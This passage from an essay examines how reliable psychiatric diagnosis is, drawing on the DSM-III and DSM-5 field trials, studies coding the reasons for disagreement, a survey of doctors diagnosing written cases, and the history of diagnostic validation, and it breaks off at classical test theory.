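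The recordings may also have overstated how well the judges agreed. When a skip rule ends the section on depression after two questions, a second rater has no further answers that could support a different opinion. In one study that Segal and colleagues describe, Riskind and colleagues videotaped interviews with 75 outpatients and did not let the interviewers skip any part of the sections on depression and generalized anxiety. The kappas were 0.72 and 0.79, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 in Norway. The patients differed too, but skipping may well have raised the Norwegian figures. If so, part of the gap between the designs comes from observation variance that skipping hid, and information variance accounts for somewhat less of the gap than the subtraction suggests.

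The gap is sometimes small. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* summarizes evidence on the SCID-5, the version for DSM-5, and describes agreement as only slightly lower in separate interviews than in joint ones. Kappa was at least 0.75 for several major diagnoses, including major depression.

Some disagreement remains even when an interview prescribes every word. The DIA-X-5 is a standardized, computer-assisted interview that leaves the interviewer much less to decide than the SCID does. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people went through it twice, about nine days apart on average. Kappa was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder but 0.30 for social anxiety disorder. With only 60 people, some of these values are probably far off, but the interviewers can hardly have caused much of the disagreement, so people must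 have answered the same questions differently the second time.

### Reasons for disagreement under explicit criteria

In *Reliability of DSM-IV Anxiety and Mood Disorders*, Brown, Di Nardo and colleagues (2001) repeated the 1962 exercise of assigning a reason to each disagreement, this time with interviewers who had explicit criteria and a structured interview. Two interviewers separately saw each of 362 outpatients at an anxiety clinic, usually within two weeks of each other. They used the Anxiety Disorders Interview Schedule, which resembles the SCID but covers anxiety in more detail.

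The interviewers first recorded their diagnoses independently, then presented the case at a weekly staff meeting. Brown or Di Nardo assigned each disagreement one main reason from a list of six:

- The patient gave the two interviewers different information.
- The patient described the same symptoms to both, but the interviewers disagreed on whether these caused enough distress or interference to count as a disorder.
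- The patient's condition had clearly changed.
- An interviewer had misapplied a rule or failed to get necessary information.
- The interviewers disagreed on whether another disorder explained the symptoms.
- The DSM-IV criteria were unclear.

The main reason for disagreement depended heavily on the disorder. For specific phobia, 62 percent of disagreements were about the threshold for diagnosis, and 22 percent arose because the patient gave the two interviewers different information. Different information accounted for 55 percent of disagreements about generalized anxiety disorder and all of those about post-traumatic stress disorder, though only 14 patients received that last diagnosis from either interviewer. A clear change in the patient was rarely the reason except in major depression, where it accounted for 9 of 53 disagreements.

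For specific phobia, these figures leave about 16 percent for the other four reasons combined, including interviewer error and unclear criteria. For every disorder except specific and social phobia, the most common reason was a difference in what patients reported. Neither interviewer error nor the category for unclear criteria was the most common reason for any disorder.

But the threshold disagreements come partly from the manual too. Suppose a woman who lives in a city is terrified of snakes but hasn't seen one in ten years. She tells both interviewers the same thing. One decides that the fear hardly affects her life, and the other thinks it matters that she turns down every invitation to the country. DSM-IV requires marked distress or interference but doesn't say how to measure either, so the interviewers use different rules for what counts as enough. This is criterion variance, even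 though the study classified it separately from unclear criteria.

It also explains why agreement was better for the patient's main disorder than for additional ones. Kappa for specific phobia was 0.86 when it was the main diagnosis and 0.71 when Brown and colleagues included additional diagnoses. The main diagnosis is by definition the one that causes the most distress or interference, so it is less often near the threshold. Similarly, interviewers' ratings of depressive symptoms correlated at 0.74, but kappa was 0.36 or lower when they had to call the depression mild, moderate or severe. They could rank patients in roughly the same order and still draw the lines between categories at different points.

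*Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* compared the two designs and coded the reasons for disagreement. A second rater scored recordings of the first interviews, and another interviewer saw the 100 women again about 11 days later. Kappas ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 for the recordings and from 0.66 to 0.79 for the second interviews.

The two methods can be checked against each other. Under DSM-5, 13 diagnoses differed between the first interview and its recording, and 41 between the first and second interviews. The second interview added 28 disagreements, close to the 30 that the researchers attributed to different answers from the women. Under ICD-11, it added 44, and they attributed 47 to different answers. Because the results are so close, the study's overall shares for information variance, 73 and 92 percent, are much more believable than if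 they rested on coding alone.

The changed answers also tended to go in one direction. In the ICD-11 mismatches, 30 involved women who reported more severe symptoms or more distress at the second interview, and only four involved women who had reported more at the first. The first interview may have taught some of them to notice or describe their problems. Twenty of the 100 women mostly or completely agreed that they understood themselves and their problems better after it. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* warns that patients may also remember the first interview and try to match those answers, or deliberately answer differently. Interviewing patients twice can therefore create some of the disagreement that a test-retest study measures, or hide some of it.

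### How these results compare with 1962

In Philadelphia, the psychiatrists had blamed the patient for only 5 percent of their disagreements and the nomenclature for most of the rest. Patients' changing answers later made up a larger share, probably in part because explicit criteria reduced the disagreements caused by the manual.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the 1962 psychiatrists had 100 disagreements, five caused by the patient and 95 by everything else. If those five remained, explicit criteria and structured interviews would have to eliminate about 93 of the other 95 for the patient's share to reach 73 percent. The threshold disagreements about phobias show that explicit criteria don't eliminate that many.

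The time between interviews is one likely reason for the remaining disagreement. The Philadelphia patients had only a few minutes between interviews, while the later patients had about a week and a half to feel different, forget something or think over what they had said.

The studies also differed in how disagreements were attributed. If Baker's abrupt manner made Ruth keep quiet about the voice, the 1962 psychiatrists could have counted this against the clinician, as a fault in his interviewing technique. In the later studies, a coder who saw that both interviewers had asked the prescribed question, and that Ruth had answered it differently, would probably have recorded a difference in the patient's report. "Information variance" is the better term because it is neutral about who caused the difference. Segal and colleagues list its causes as including the clinician's phrasing, probing and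 rapport with the patient, as well as inconsistent answers from the patient.

The people doing the coding also had different motives in the two studies. The 1962 psychiatrists had reason to blame the manual, whereas Brown and Di Nardo had helped write the interview they were testing and had some reason to prefer explanations that did not involve the interview or the people they had trained. Their interviewers had also passed a certification that included matching a senior colleague's diagnoses in three of five consecutive interviews without a procedural error, so interviewer error would almost certainly be more common in an ordinary clinic.

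Finally, the patients were not comparable. Brown and colleagues' anxiety study excluded anyone with current hallucinations or delusions, or a current alcohol or drug problem, so Ruth, who heard an accusing voice, could not have taken part. The women in the sexual dysfunction study were volunteers who knew what their problem was. Neither study can show how explicit criteria changed the reasons for disagreement about schizophrenia, which had caused much of the trouble in the 1960s.

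### What a fixed question can miss

Nordgaard and colleagues argue that prescribed questions can produce agreement on the wrong information. They describe a 27-year-old man who had both a fully structured interview and a conversational one. In the first, the interviewer asked whether thoughts that were not his own had ever been put into his head, a classic symptom of schizophrenia. He said no, and his answers as a whole led to a diagnosis of major depression.

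In the conversation, the interviewer asked another question based on his earlier remarks about having too many thoughts. He said the thoughts sometimes took over and he couldn't control them. When the interviewer asked whether they ever felt alien, he said the more solemn ones seemed to come from elsewhere, and then that God sent them. Nordgaard and colleagues suggest that he may not have recognized his experience in the blunt first question, or may have needed to talk around it for a while before he could put it into words.

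*Does method matter?* (Kvig and Nilssen, 2023) compared two ways of diagnosing 55 patients on their first admission to a Norwegian unit for psychosis. A trained social worker interviewed the patients with the SCID. Separately, experienced clinicians held conversational interviews, and a team then agreed on a diagnosis using everything known about each patient. Kappa between the SCID diagnoses and the team's was 0.21, close to the 0.18 that Nordgaard's group found in a similar study in 2012.

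If the team was right, nearly all of the SCID's errors on schizophrenia were missed cases. The SCID identified 16 of the 35 patients whom the team diagnosed with schizophrenia, and gave that diagnosis to only one of the other 20. Of the 19 missed patients, seven got no firm diagnosis and six got a diagnosis such as substance abuse or anxiety. We would expect this pattern if patients were denying their symptoms or failing to recognize them in the questions.

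The study is weaker evidence against fixed questions than the kappa suggests, because the two procedures differed in many other ways. The team had medical records, relatives' accounts and observations from the ward, where patients stayed for 17 weeks on average, while the social worker had one interview of about an hour and a half. If a man tells nobody about his voices but his mother has heard him answering them, the team will do better than the SCID even if its conversation with him revealed no more. Kvig and Nilssen cite another study in which nearly 14 percent of first-admission patients with psychosis denied all their psychotic symptoms in a structured interview and a third revealed only some of them. Some of those patients would presumably have denied them in an unstructured conversation too.

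The two sides also differed in expertise. A psychiatrist might have followed up a hesitant "no" from a patient like Nordgaard's, as the SCID allows. Kvig and Nilssen don't conclude that structured interviews fail, only that people without a solid knowledge of psychopathology should not use them for diagnosis in clinical practice. But more experience may not bring more agreement. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, where doctors diagnosed written cases, agreement did not differ significantly between psychiatrists and residents, or between doctors with under five years' experience and those with fifteen or more. However, that study tested how doctors interpret findings, and an experienced interviewer's main advantage could be in getting the patient to reveal them.

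Low agreement between structured and ordinary interviews seems to be common. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews*, pooled 15 results from 13 studies of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and found an average kappa of 0.41. The results ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, and some of the structured methods were questionnaires that patients filled in themselves. The average also doesn't show which method was wrong. A clinician who talks freely may uncover a delusion that the SCID misses, or may settle on schizophrenia too early and never ask about mania.

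Nordgaard and colleagues call that kind of free conversation notoriously unreliable. In the interview they recommend, a trained psychiatrist lets the patient's story set the order of the questions but must still gather enough to score every item on a list. The SCID also allows a skilled interviewer to depart from the script, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. A direct test would compare both formats on similar patients, using equally experienced clinicians without access to records. In each format, two clinicians would interview each patient separately. The results would show whether the conversational format brings out more symptoms and how much it reduces agreement.

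Interviewers can get some of the missing information from outside the interview, as the SCID's user's guide permits. In a study by Basco and colleagues that Kvig and Nilssen cite, trained psychiatric nurses using the SCID made significantly better diagnoses when they also had the patients' medical records.

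## Whether agreement improved after DSM-III

Showing that DSM-III improved agreement requires a figure from before it, and most people take that figure from *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974), which recalculated the results of six earlier studies as kappas. Kirk and Kutchins report that the kappas covered 18 diagnostic categories, ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 and averaged 0.52. An average of 0.52 means that psychiatrists disagreed a little less than half as often as they would have by chance.

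Spitzer and Fleiss called reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, alcoholism, and organic brain syndrome as a broad class. For all three, psychiatrists often have firmer evidence than an interview, such as a test score or a history of drinking. Spitzer and Fleiss called reliability "no better than fair" for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for everything else.

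Kirk and Kutchins point out that these labels overlapped. Categories called poor had kappas from about 0.1 to 0.6, those called fair from about 0.3 to 0.7, and those called satisfactory from about 0.6 to 0.9, so a kappa of 0.60 could have been given any of the three labels. They also note that the same results could have been presented as good news, since agreement was better than chance for every category in every study. Spitzer had a reason to emphasize the poor agreement, because he was developing diagnostic criteria to improve it.

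But the level of agreement is not good, whatever label it is given. Suppose psychiatrists give a particular diagnosis to one patient in five, with a kappa of 0.52. A second psychiatrist would confirm only about 62 percent of the first one's diagnoses.

### The DSM-III field trials

To test DSM-III, its developers invited clinicians and researchers across the United States to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. The clinicians interviewed as they usually did, without a set structure. For about a third of the patients, both clinicians rated the same interview, and for the rest, they rated separate ones. The trials had two phases, and the developers also ran a study using written case summaries.

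*DSM-III field trials* gives the first results, for 281 adults. For Axis I, which covers the main clinical disorders, kappa was 0.78 in joint interviews and 0.66 in separate ones. For Axis II, mainly the personality disorders, the corresponding values were 0.61 and 0.54.

Later writers more often quote the manual's overall kappa of 0.72 for Axis I. That figure probably mixes the two designs, since a third of patients at 0.78 and two thirds at 0.66 would average 0.70. For a patient seeking a second opinion, 0.66 is the better guide.

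The developers wrote in the manual that reliability was "far greater" than with DSM-II and that the results were much better than they had expected. They had a decent case, since the participants were diagnosing patients in ordinary clinics and weren't a research team that had trained together for months. Even if we use the kappa of 0.66, disagreement fell from 48 percent of the chance level in the older studies to 34 percent, a relative drop of 29 percent. For schizophrenia, kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.81, a 56 percent drop in disagreement, though the 0.81 may include joint interviews.

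Kirk and Kutchins's first objection was that the kappas were for broad classes of disorder. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder, they counted as agreeing perfectly, because both had diagnosed a personality disorder. This objection is serious if the aim is to know whether clinicians could use the new criteria, since the criteria define specific disorders. It matters less for comparing agreement before and after DSM-III, because some of the older categories were broad too. For example, both the 1974 review and the DSM-III trials grouped depression and mania together.

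Second, some of the kappas were based on very few patients. Six of the 13 Axis I kappas for children in the first phase were 1.00. Three of those were based on one patient, one on two patients, and two on four. Suppose two clinicians each assess 100 children and diagnose a rare disorder in only one, the same child. Kappa is 1.00. If one clinician had given that child a different diagnosis, kappa would have been 0. The overall kappa for adults is much less sensitive to a single diagnosis because it pools hundreds of patients.

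Kirk and Kutchins also object that the developers called the reliability of the major classes "extremely good", although the kappas for individual classes ranged from 0 to 1. Between 1974 and 1980, Spitzer went from needing to show that there was a problem to needing to show that he had solved it, and the adjectives he used for reliability changed more than the kappas did.

Finally, no study directly compared DSM-III with its predecessors. This is the strongest objection, but it also counts against Kirk and Kutchins's conclusion that reliability was "much the same" as 30 years earlier. Their main evidence is the 1992 test of the SCID, which found an average kappa of 0.61 in patients. That was disappointing for such a careful study, but still higher than 0.52.

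Later critics also pointed out that the clinicians in the trials chose which patients to diagnose, and that nobody checked whether they sent in every result or whether the two clinicians in each pair made their diagnoses independently. A pair who disagreed badly could have withheld the result. These problems would tend to raise kappa without showing up in the published figures.

For the mood disorders, the size of the improvement depends on which kappa from the DSM-III trials one uses. The 1974 kappa for the whole class was 0.41, and the figure usually quoted from the trials is 0.83. But another kappa from the trials, apparently for separate interviews in the first phase, is 0.59. The rise from 0.41 to 0.59 may be a real improvement, but it would not have supported the claim that DSM-III had solved the problem.

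### The DSM-5 field trials

Three decades later, the American Psychiatric Association ran a more rigorous test. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes trials at 11 academic centers, seven for adults and four for children and adolescents. The researchers screened consecutive patients and sampled more heavily from those with rarer disorders, to get enough cases for a useful kappa. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient separately, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis.

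The clinicians interviewed in their usual way and then went through a computerized checklist of the DSM-5 criteria, so they had the criteria in front of them when they recorded a diagnosis. The checklist could remind a clinician that sleep counts toward depression, but if she hadn't asked about sleep, she might have to guess.

Of the 15 adult diagnoses with enough patients, major neurocognitive disorder, the new name for dementia, was the most reliable, with a kappa of 0.78. Post-traumatic stress disorder was next at 0.67. Kappa was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. It was zero for a proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression.

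*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, by Boberg and colleagues, sets some of these kappas beside the earlier ones:

| | Six older studies | Helzer's group, 1977 | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.82 for mania, 0.55 for depression | 0.83 | 0.56 for bipolar I, 0.28 for major depression |
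| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 for generalized anxiety |

The rows use different definitions of agreement, so the last column doesn't show that forty years of work achieved nothing or made things worse. In the DSM-III trials, two clinicians counted as agreeing if they both diagnosed any anxiety disorder, whereas in the DSM-5 trials they had to agree on generalized anxiety disorder specifically.

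The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so a revision can't explain the low kappa of 0.28. The researchers also scored generalized anxiety disorder by both the old and the proposed criteria, and the choice of criteria made little difference. In the 1992 SCID study, which used similar criteria for depression but a structured interview, kappa in patients was 0.64. Most of the gap between the two kappas for depression must therefore come from how the clinicians interviewed and which patients they saw.

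A kappa of 0.28 is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into the chance that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis. If each clinician gives the diagnosis to a share *P* of patients, that chance is κ + *P*(1 − κ). If the first clinician did not make the diagnosis, the chance that the second one does is *P*(1 − κ). Four of the trials give these results:

| Diagnosis and site | Kappa | Share of patients diagnosed | Second clinician confirms the diagnosis | Second clinician makes it when the first did not |
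|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, Houston | 0.69 | 42% | 82% | 13% |
| Schizophrenia, Toronto | 0.50 | 37% | 69% | 19% |
| Major depression, Houston | 0.25 | 36% | 52% | 27% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder, Philadelphia | 0.20 | 20% | 36% | 16% |

When one clinician in Houston diagnosed a patient with depression, there was about an even chance that a second clinician would make the same diagnosis. When a clinician in Philadelphia diagnosed generalized anxiety disorder, a second clinician agreed less than half the time.

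*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the trials, equates a kappa of 0.46 with two colleagues agreeing 85 percent of the time on an illness that a tenth of patients have. The arithmetic seems to be wrong. If each colleague diagnoses the illness in a tenth of the patients, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance, so 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. A kappa of 0.46 would require about 90 percent agreement.

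Agreement also differed a great deal between sites. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Clinicians at both sites in each pair had the same criteria and checklist, so the wording can't fully explain the differences. It could still contribute, because an ambiguous phrase causes disagreement only over patients it doesn't clearly include or exclude, and one clinic may see more such patients than another.

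Regier and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about depression and anxiety arose because patients had several disorders at once. Suppose Adams and Baker both see a veteran who has nightmares, drinks heavily, worries constantly and has lost interest in everything. Adams works through the criteria and records post-traumatic stress disorder, alcohol use disorder, generalized anxiety disorder and major depression. Baker thinks the trauma explains all the symptoms and records only the first. They agree about post-traumatic stress disorder and disagree about the other three. This would produce the pattern in Houston, where most patients with any of these four disorders had more than one of them.

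Later editions dropped many of DSM-III's rules of precedence, so clinicians could record every disorder they found, but not all clinicians did. The change may have made the records both more informative and less reliable.

Patients' own ratings also suggest that the disagreement came mostly from clinicians' questions, interpretations and decisions about which disorders to record, rather than from real changes in the patients. According to the editorial, when adult patients rated their depression on a questionnaire twice, the two ratings agreed at above 0.6 on a measure similar to kappa. The ratings should have agreed less well if the patients had changed much between visits or had no stable view of how depressed they were. The comparison with the clinicians' 0.28 is loose, because ratings on a scale can differ slightly and still count as mostly agreeing.

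### How high a kappa should be

The argument over these results began before anyone had seen them. In January 2012 the statistician Helena Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 team wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They thought 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 was acceptable. To support this, they cited studies from other areas of medicine in which two doctors examined the same patients. The kappas in those studies were 0.36 to 0.60 for judging anemia from the inside of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

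In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) objected that researchers had long considered kappas below 0.4 poor. Agreement between separate interviews in their own DSM-III trials had reached 0.66, so ordinary clinicians could evidently do better than the proposed standard. They also pointed out that psychiatry would be adopting as its standard a level of agreement that researchers studying skin infections had called poor in their own results.

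The medical comparison has another problem. A doctor who can't decide whether an eyelid looks pale can order a blood test, but a psychiatrist diagnosing depression usually has only the interview. Reliability therefore matters more for the interview than for the eyelid check.

In their reply to Spitzer and his co-authors, the DSM-5 researchers argued that the DSM-III kappa of 0.66 was probably inflated, because the clinicians in those trials had chosen their own patients. They added that only three diagnostic classes in the trials had included 25 or more cases, and their kappas were between 0.54 and 0.65. They thought standards should reflect the reliability of diagnoses that doctors find useful, and that Fleiss had set his standards when people had little experience with kappa.

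After the trials, the team called kappas of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". The last label was harsher than "acceptable", so they did not simply relax their standards to fit the results. But these labels made a kappa of 0.46 for schizophrenia good, whereas in 1974 Spitzer and Fleiss had called 0.57 no better than fair. Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* describes this as moving the goalposts. It notes that DSM-III's supporters had offered kappas above 0.7 as proof of the manual's reliability, whether or not those figures were justified.

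The best defense of the lower standard is that the DSM-5 trials were a harder test. In the DSM-IV trials, trained interviewers used structured interviews with carefully selected patients, and two clinicians often rated the same videotape. In the DSM-5 trials, clinicians interviewed patients separately and in their usual way, and the trials did not exclude patients who had several disorders or an unclear clinical picture. We should expect lower kappas under these conditions even if the criteria are just as good.

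This defense is weaker for the comparison with DSM-III, because clinicians in those trials also used ordinary interviews and mostly conducted them separately. The DSM-5 trials still made agreement harder in other ways, since clinicians could not pick their patients and had to agree on specific disorders. No one can say how much of the drop these differences explain. Nobody has shown that agreement fell after 1980, but the DSM-III trials can't establish that it stayed high.

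The DSM-5 figure for depression was lower than the SCID figure because the test was harder, but the low kappa still matters because ordinary clinics work much more like the harder test. A kappa of 0.28 might be tolerable for a very rare disorder, where a handful of errors can outnumber the real cases. But depression was not rare at the adult sites, where clinicians diagnosed it in 19 to 37 percent of patients.

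### Nine written cases in 19 countries

Most of the trials described so far let clinicians ask their own questions, so low kappas could reflect poor interviewing as much as poor criteria. In a 2025 survey, Boberg and colleagues removed the interview by sending written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 15 European and four South American countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases at random and chose a diagnosis from a list of 30. The list came from ICD-10, the previous edition of the international classification, which has explicit criteria much like those of DSM-III.

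The doctors made 1,902 diagnoses. The overall alpha of 0.48 corresponds to about 55 percent agreement, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Boberg and colleagues counted some related diagnoses as matches, such as two subtypes of schizophrenia, so agreement on exact diagnoses was lower.

The average hides a large difference between the cases. The study gives the most common diagnoses for each one, and from these we can calculate roughly how often two doctors would agree:

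| Case, by the researchers' diagnosis | Most common answers | Two doctors agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schizophrenia | Obsessive-compulsive disorder 41%, schizophrenia 37% | 31% |
| 2. Schizophrenia | Personality disorder 45%, schizophrenia 43% | 39% |
| 3. Schizophrenia | Schizophrenia 54%, bipolar disorder 25% | 35% |
| 4. Schizotypal disorder | Schizotypal disorder 38%, autism 21%, schizophrenia 13% | 22% |
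| 5. Bipolar disorder | Bipolar disorder 94% | 88% |
| 6. Depression | Depression 88% | 77% |
| 7. Anxiety disorder | Anxiety disorder 73%, depression 17% | 56% |
| 8. Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Obsessive-compulsive disorder 92% | 85% |
| 9. Personality disorder | Personality disorder 72%, bipolar disorder 13% | 54% |

Two doctors would agree about 32 percent of the time on the first four cases, all of them schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder, and about 72 percent of the time on the other five. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many difficult cases the researchers chose to include. If only one case in ten had been like the first four, raw agreement would have been about 68 percent.

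For this reason, Boberg and colleagues' suggestion that the results are an upper bound on agreement in ordinary clinics is doubtful. They correctly argue that real clinics add differences in interviewing to the differences in judgment, but many clinics also see a larger share of straightforward patients.

Since every doctor had the same text, the remaining sources of disagreement are observation variance, criterion variance and plain mistakes. The official criteria may not have removed most of the criterion variance, because the survey did not instruct doctors to apply them systematically, and the published description mentions giving doctors a list of diagnoses, not the criteria. The doctors probably worked from memory or a general impression, as many do in practice. The survey is therefore good evidence of how doctors diagnose when explicit criteria exist, but weak evidence of how well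 those criteria work when doctors use them.

In the first case, the doctors split almost evenly between obsessive-compulsive disorder and schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors fixed on the obvious obsessions and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms. Under ICD-10, schizophrenia takes precedence if the patient has both. A doctor who recognized both and still chose obsessive-compulsive disorder broke a settled rule, which is an observer error. Another might have read the same strange thoughts as obsessions rather than delusions, which is observation variance. A third might never have learned the order of precedence and chosen the disorder that best fit the patient, using a private rule instead of the official one. Since the doctors recorded only a final diagnosis, we can't tell how many did each.

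Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Careless doctors would have scattered their answers over the list, but in the second case 88 percent chose one of two diagnoses. Experience also had no clear benefit, which suggests that the doctors had settled habits that practice alone doesn't correct.

Kirk and Kutchins note that agreement in the DSM-III trials was lower for written case summaries than for live patients, even though every clinician had read the same words. The developers may have picked difficult cases for the summaries. Or clinicians who work together may agree about live patients partly because they know each other's views and the clinic's usual patients, which wouldn't help them diagnose a stranger from a written summary.

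### Whether clinicians follow the criteria

Explicit criteria can reduce disagreement only if clinicians apply them. Tzur Bitan, Grossman Giron and colleagues (2018), in *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis*, asked 175 Israeli psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians how often they had taken part in diagnosing schizophrenia in a patient who didn't meet the DSM criteria. About 54 percent said they had done so at least once.

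About half of the clinicians reported taking part in schizophrenia diagnoses that ignored the criteria, but they reported this for a much smaller share of cases. Some 43 percent answered "rarely", which the questionnaire defined as less than 1 percent of cases, and 11 percent answered "frequently", defined as 5 to 10 percent. The results seem to fold two other options, "occasionally" and "very frequently", into these answers. Even if everyone who answered "rarely" had done it in 5 percent of cases, and everyone who answered "frequently" in 10 percent, the average would be only about 3 percent. The question was also about taking part in a staff meeting, so it would count a junior psychologist who had argued against the diagnosis and lost.

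On the other hand, clinicians can report only the departures they noticed. Someone who has misremembered the criteria for twenty years would honestly answer "never". If doctors overlooked the order of precedence in Boberg's first case, they presumably didn't know they were departing from the criteria.

About 62 percent of the clinicians in the Israeli survey also said they had at some time disagreed with a diagnosis of schizophrenia even though the patient met the criteria. They evidently had their own idea of schizophrenia and judged the official definition against it. Of the 60 psychiatrists with authority to make the diagnosis, 44 had given it despite their colleagues' objections.

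Clinicians sometimes depart from the criteria deliberately. One reason the clinicians considered was that a diagnosis of schizophrenia can help a patient get into a rehabilitation program or obtain other benefits. Psychiatrists who agreed more with reasons of this kind were more likely to say that they often gave disputed diagnoses, but only nine said they did, too few to rely on. Kirk and Kutchins also mention insurance payments and fear of stigma as influences on diagnosis in ordinary practice. If Adams and Baker agree on Ruth's symptoms and on what the manual says, but Baker writes down the diagnosis that Ruth's insurer will pay for, their records will differ. None of the five sources of variance covers this well, and neither clearer criteria nor a better interview would prevent it.

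For these reasons, field trial results may not carry over to ordinary practice, and there is little direct evidence about agreement there. Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025) reviewed 93 studies of agreement in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*. But Rocha Neto, Telles-Correia and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-Standard Diagnostic Assessment reliability in psychiatry* that researchers have seldom tested agreement without structured interviews since the 1970s.

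Hospital records allow an indirect comparison of diagnosis before and after explicit criteria. Denmark used ICD-8, with prose descriptions like those of DSM-II, until 1994, when it adopted the research criteria of ICD-10 for everyday use. *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era* (Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues, 2016) compared the discharge diagnoses of five psychiatric departments in Copenhagen from 1980 to 1985 with those from 2001 to 2010, covering about 50,000 patients in each period. Because the departments served neighboring districts with similar populations, their figures should have moved closer together if the new criteria had made their doctors diagnose more alike.

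On the whole, the departments' figures did not become more consistent. The share of patients with schizophrenia ranged from 10 to 19 percent across the departments in the first period and from 19 to 28 percent in the second. The gap was slightly wider in the second period in percentage points, but narrower in proportion. For mood disorders, the range widened from 12–20 percent to 20–35 percent. Within each department, the figures were no steadier from year to year than before.

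The evidence is indirect, because two departments can have identical percentages and disagree about every patient, or have different percentages because their patients differ. The number of psychiatric beds also fell by more than half between the two periods, which changed who was admitted. But one difference between departments is hard to attribute to their patients. In the 1970s, a psychiatrist trained in the United States introduced the concept of schizotypy, a mild condition related to schizophrenia, at one department, and went on to train the doctors who later ran a second one. In the ICD-10 period, all five departments had the same criteria, but that second department diagnosed schizotypal disorder in 7.6 percent of its patients, while the other four did so in 1.4 to 2.6 percent. Its doctors may have been stretching the criteria, or asking about symptoms that their colleagues elsewhere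 overlooked.

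## Why agreement does not make a diagnosis correct

If Adams and Baker both diagnose Ruth with depression, they may both be wrong. The psychiatrists behind DSM-III knew this, and planned to get psychiatrists to agree first and then use research to establish which diagnoses were correct.

Spitzer and Fleiss had argued for this order in 1974. A reliable classification may still be invalid, they wrote, but "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". If one hospital diagnoses schizophrenia where another diagnoses mania, for example, researchers can hardly find out whether schizophrenia runs in families. *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (Andreasen, 2006) quotes the introduction to DSM-III as saying that most of the criteria rested on clinical judgment and had not yet been fully validated by data on the course of illness, outcome, family history and response to treatment.

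### The tests that were supposed to follow

Eli Robins and Samuel Guze of the St. Louis group had already proposed a way to validate a diagnosis, in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970). It had five parts. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a 2009 review, compares each with what researchers had found since:

| Test | What would support the diagnosis | Findings by 2009 |
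|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Symptoms and other features that occur together | Symptoms still define the disorders |
| Laboratory study | A physical or psychological test result typical of the disorder | No abnormality specific to any one disorder |
| Exclusion of other disorders | Patients who don't also fit a neighboring diagnosis | Many patients fit several diagnoses |
| Follow-up study | Patients who keep the diagnosis and have similar outcomes | Many diagnoses change over time |
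| Family study | More cases of the same disorder among close relatives | Several different disorders in one family |

Robins and Guze expected some diagnoses to fail their tests and planned to revise them. If half the patients with a diagnosis recovered and the rest deteriorated, researchers would look for early differences between the two groups, rewrite the description and test again. Robins and Guze applied this method to schizophrenia and concluded from follow-up and family studies that cases with a good prognosis were a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. DSM-III's distinction between schizophrenia and schizophreniform disorder rests partly on that conclusion. But *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) says that nobody applied the method systematically in writing DSM-III or its revisions.

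Robins and Guze counted a higher rate of the same disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence for a diagnosis. But Kendell and Jablensky (2003) point out in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* that this is equally compatible with continuous variation. For example, tall parents tend to have tall children, but no natural line separates tall people from everyone else. When their own criteria predicted outcomes imperfectly, Robins and Guze concluded that the criteria needed refining. If prognosis varies continuously from good to poor, refining the criteria would not have helped.

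The poor results don't mean that the disorders are inventions. Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, notes that about 1 percent of people have schizophrenia, compared with about 9 percent of those with an affected brother or sister. Psychiatrists in different cultures also describe similar groups of symptoms. A category made up by a committee would be unlikely to show either pattern. The diagnosis identifies something real, but its boundaries may be in the wrong place, or the condition may have no sharp boundaries.

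### How reliability limits validity

Statisticians can say exactly how far low reliability limits a diagnosis. The idea goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for measurement error, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, recounts. In classical test theory, a score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error. Reliability, written $\rho$ here, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true scores:

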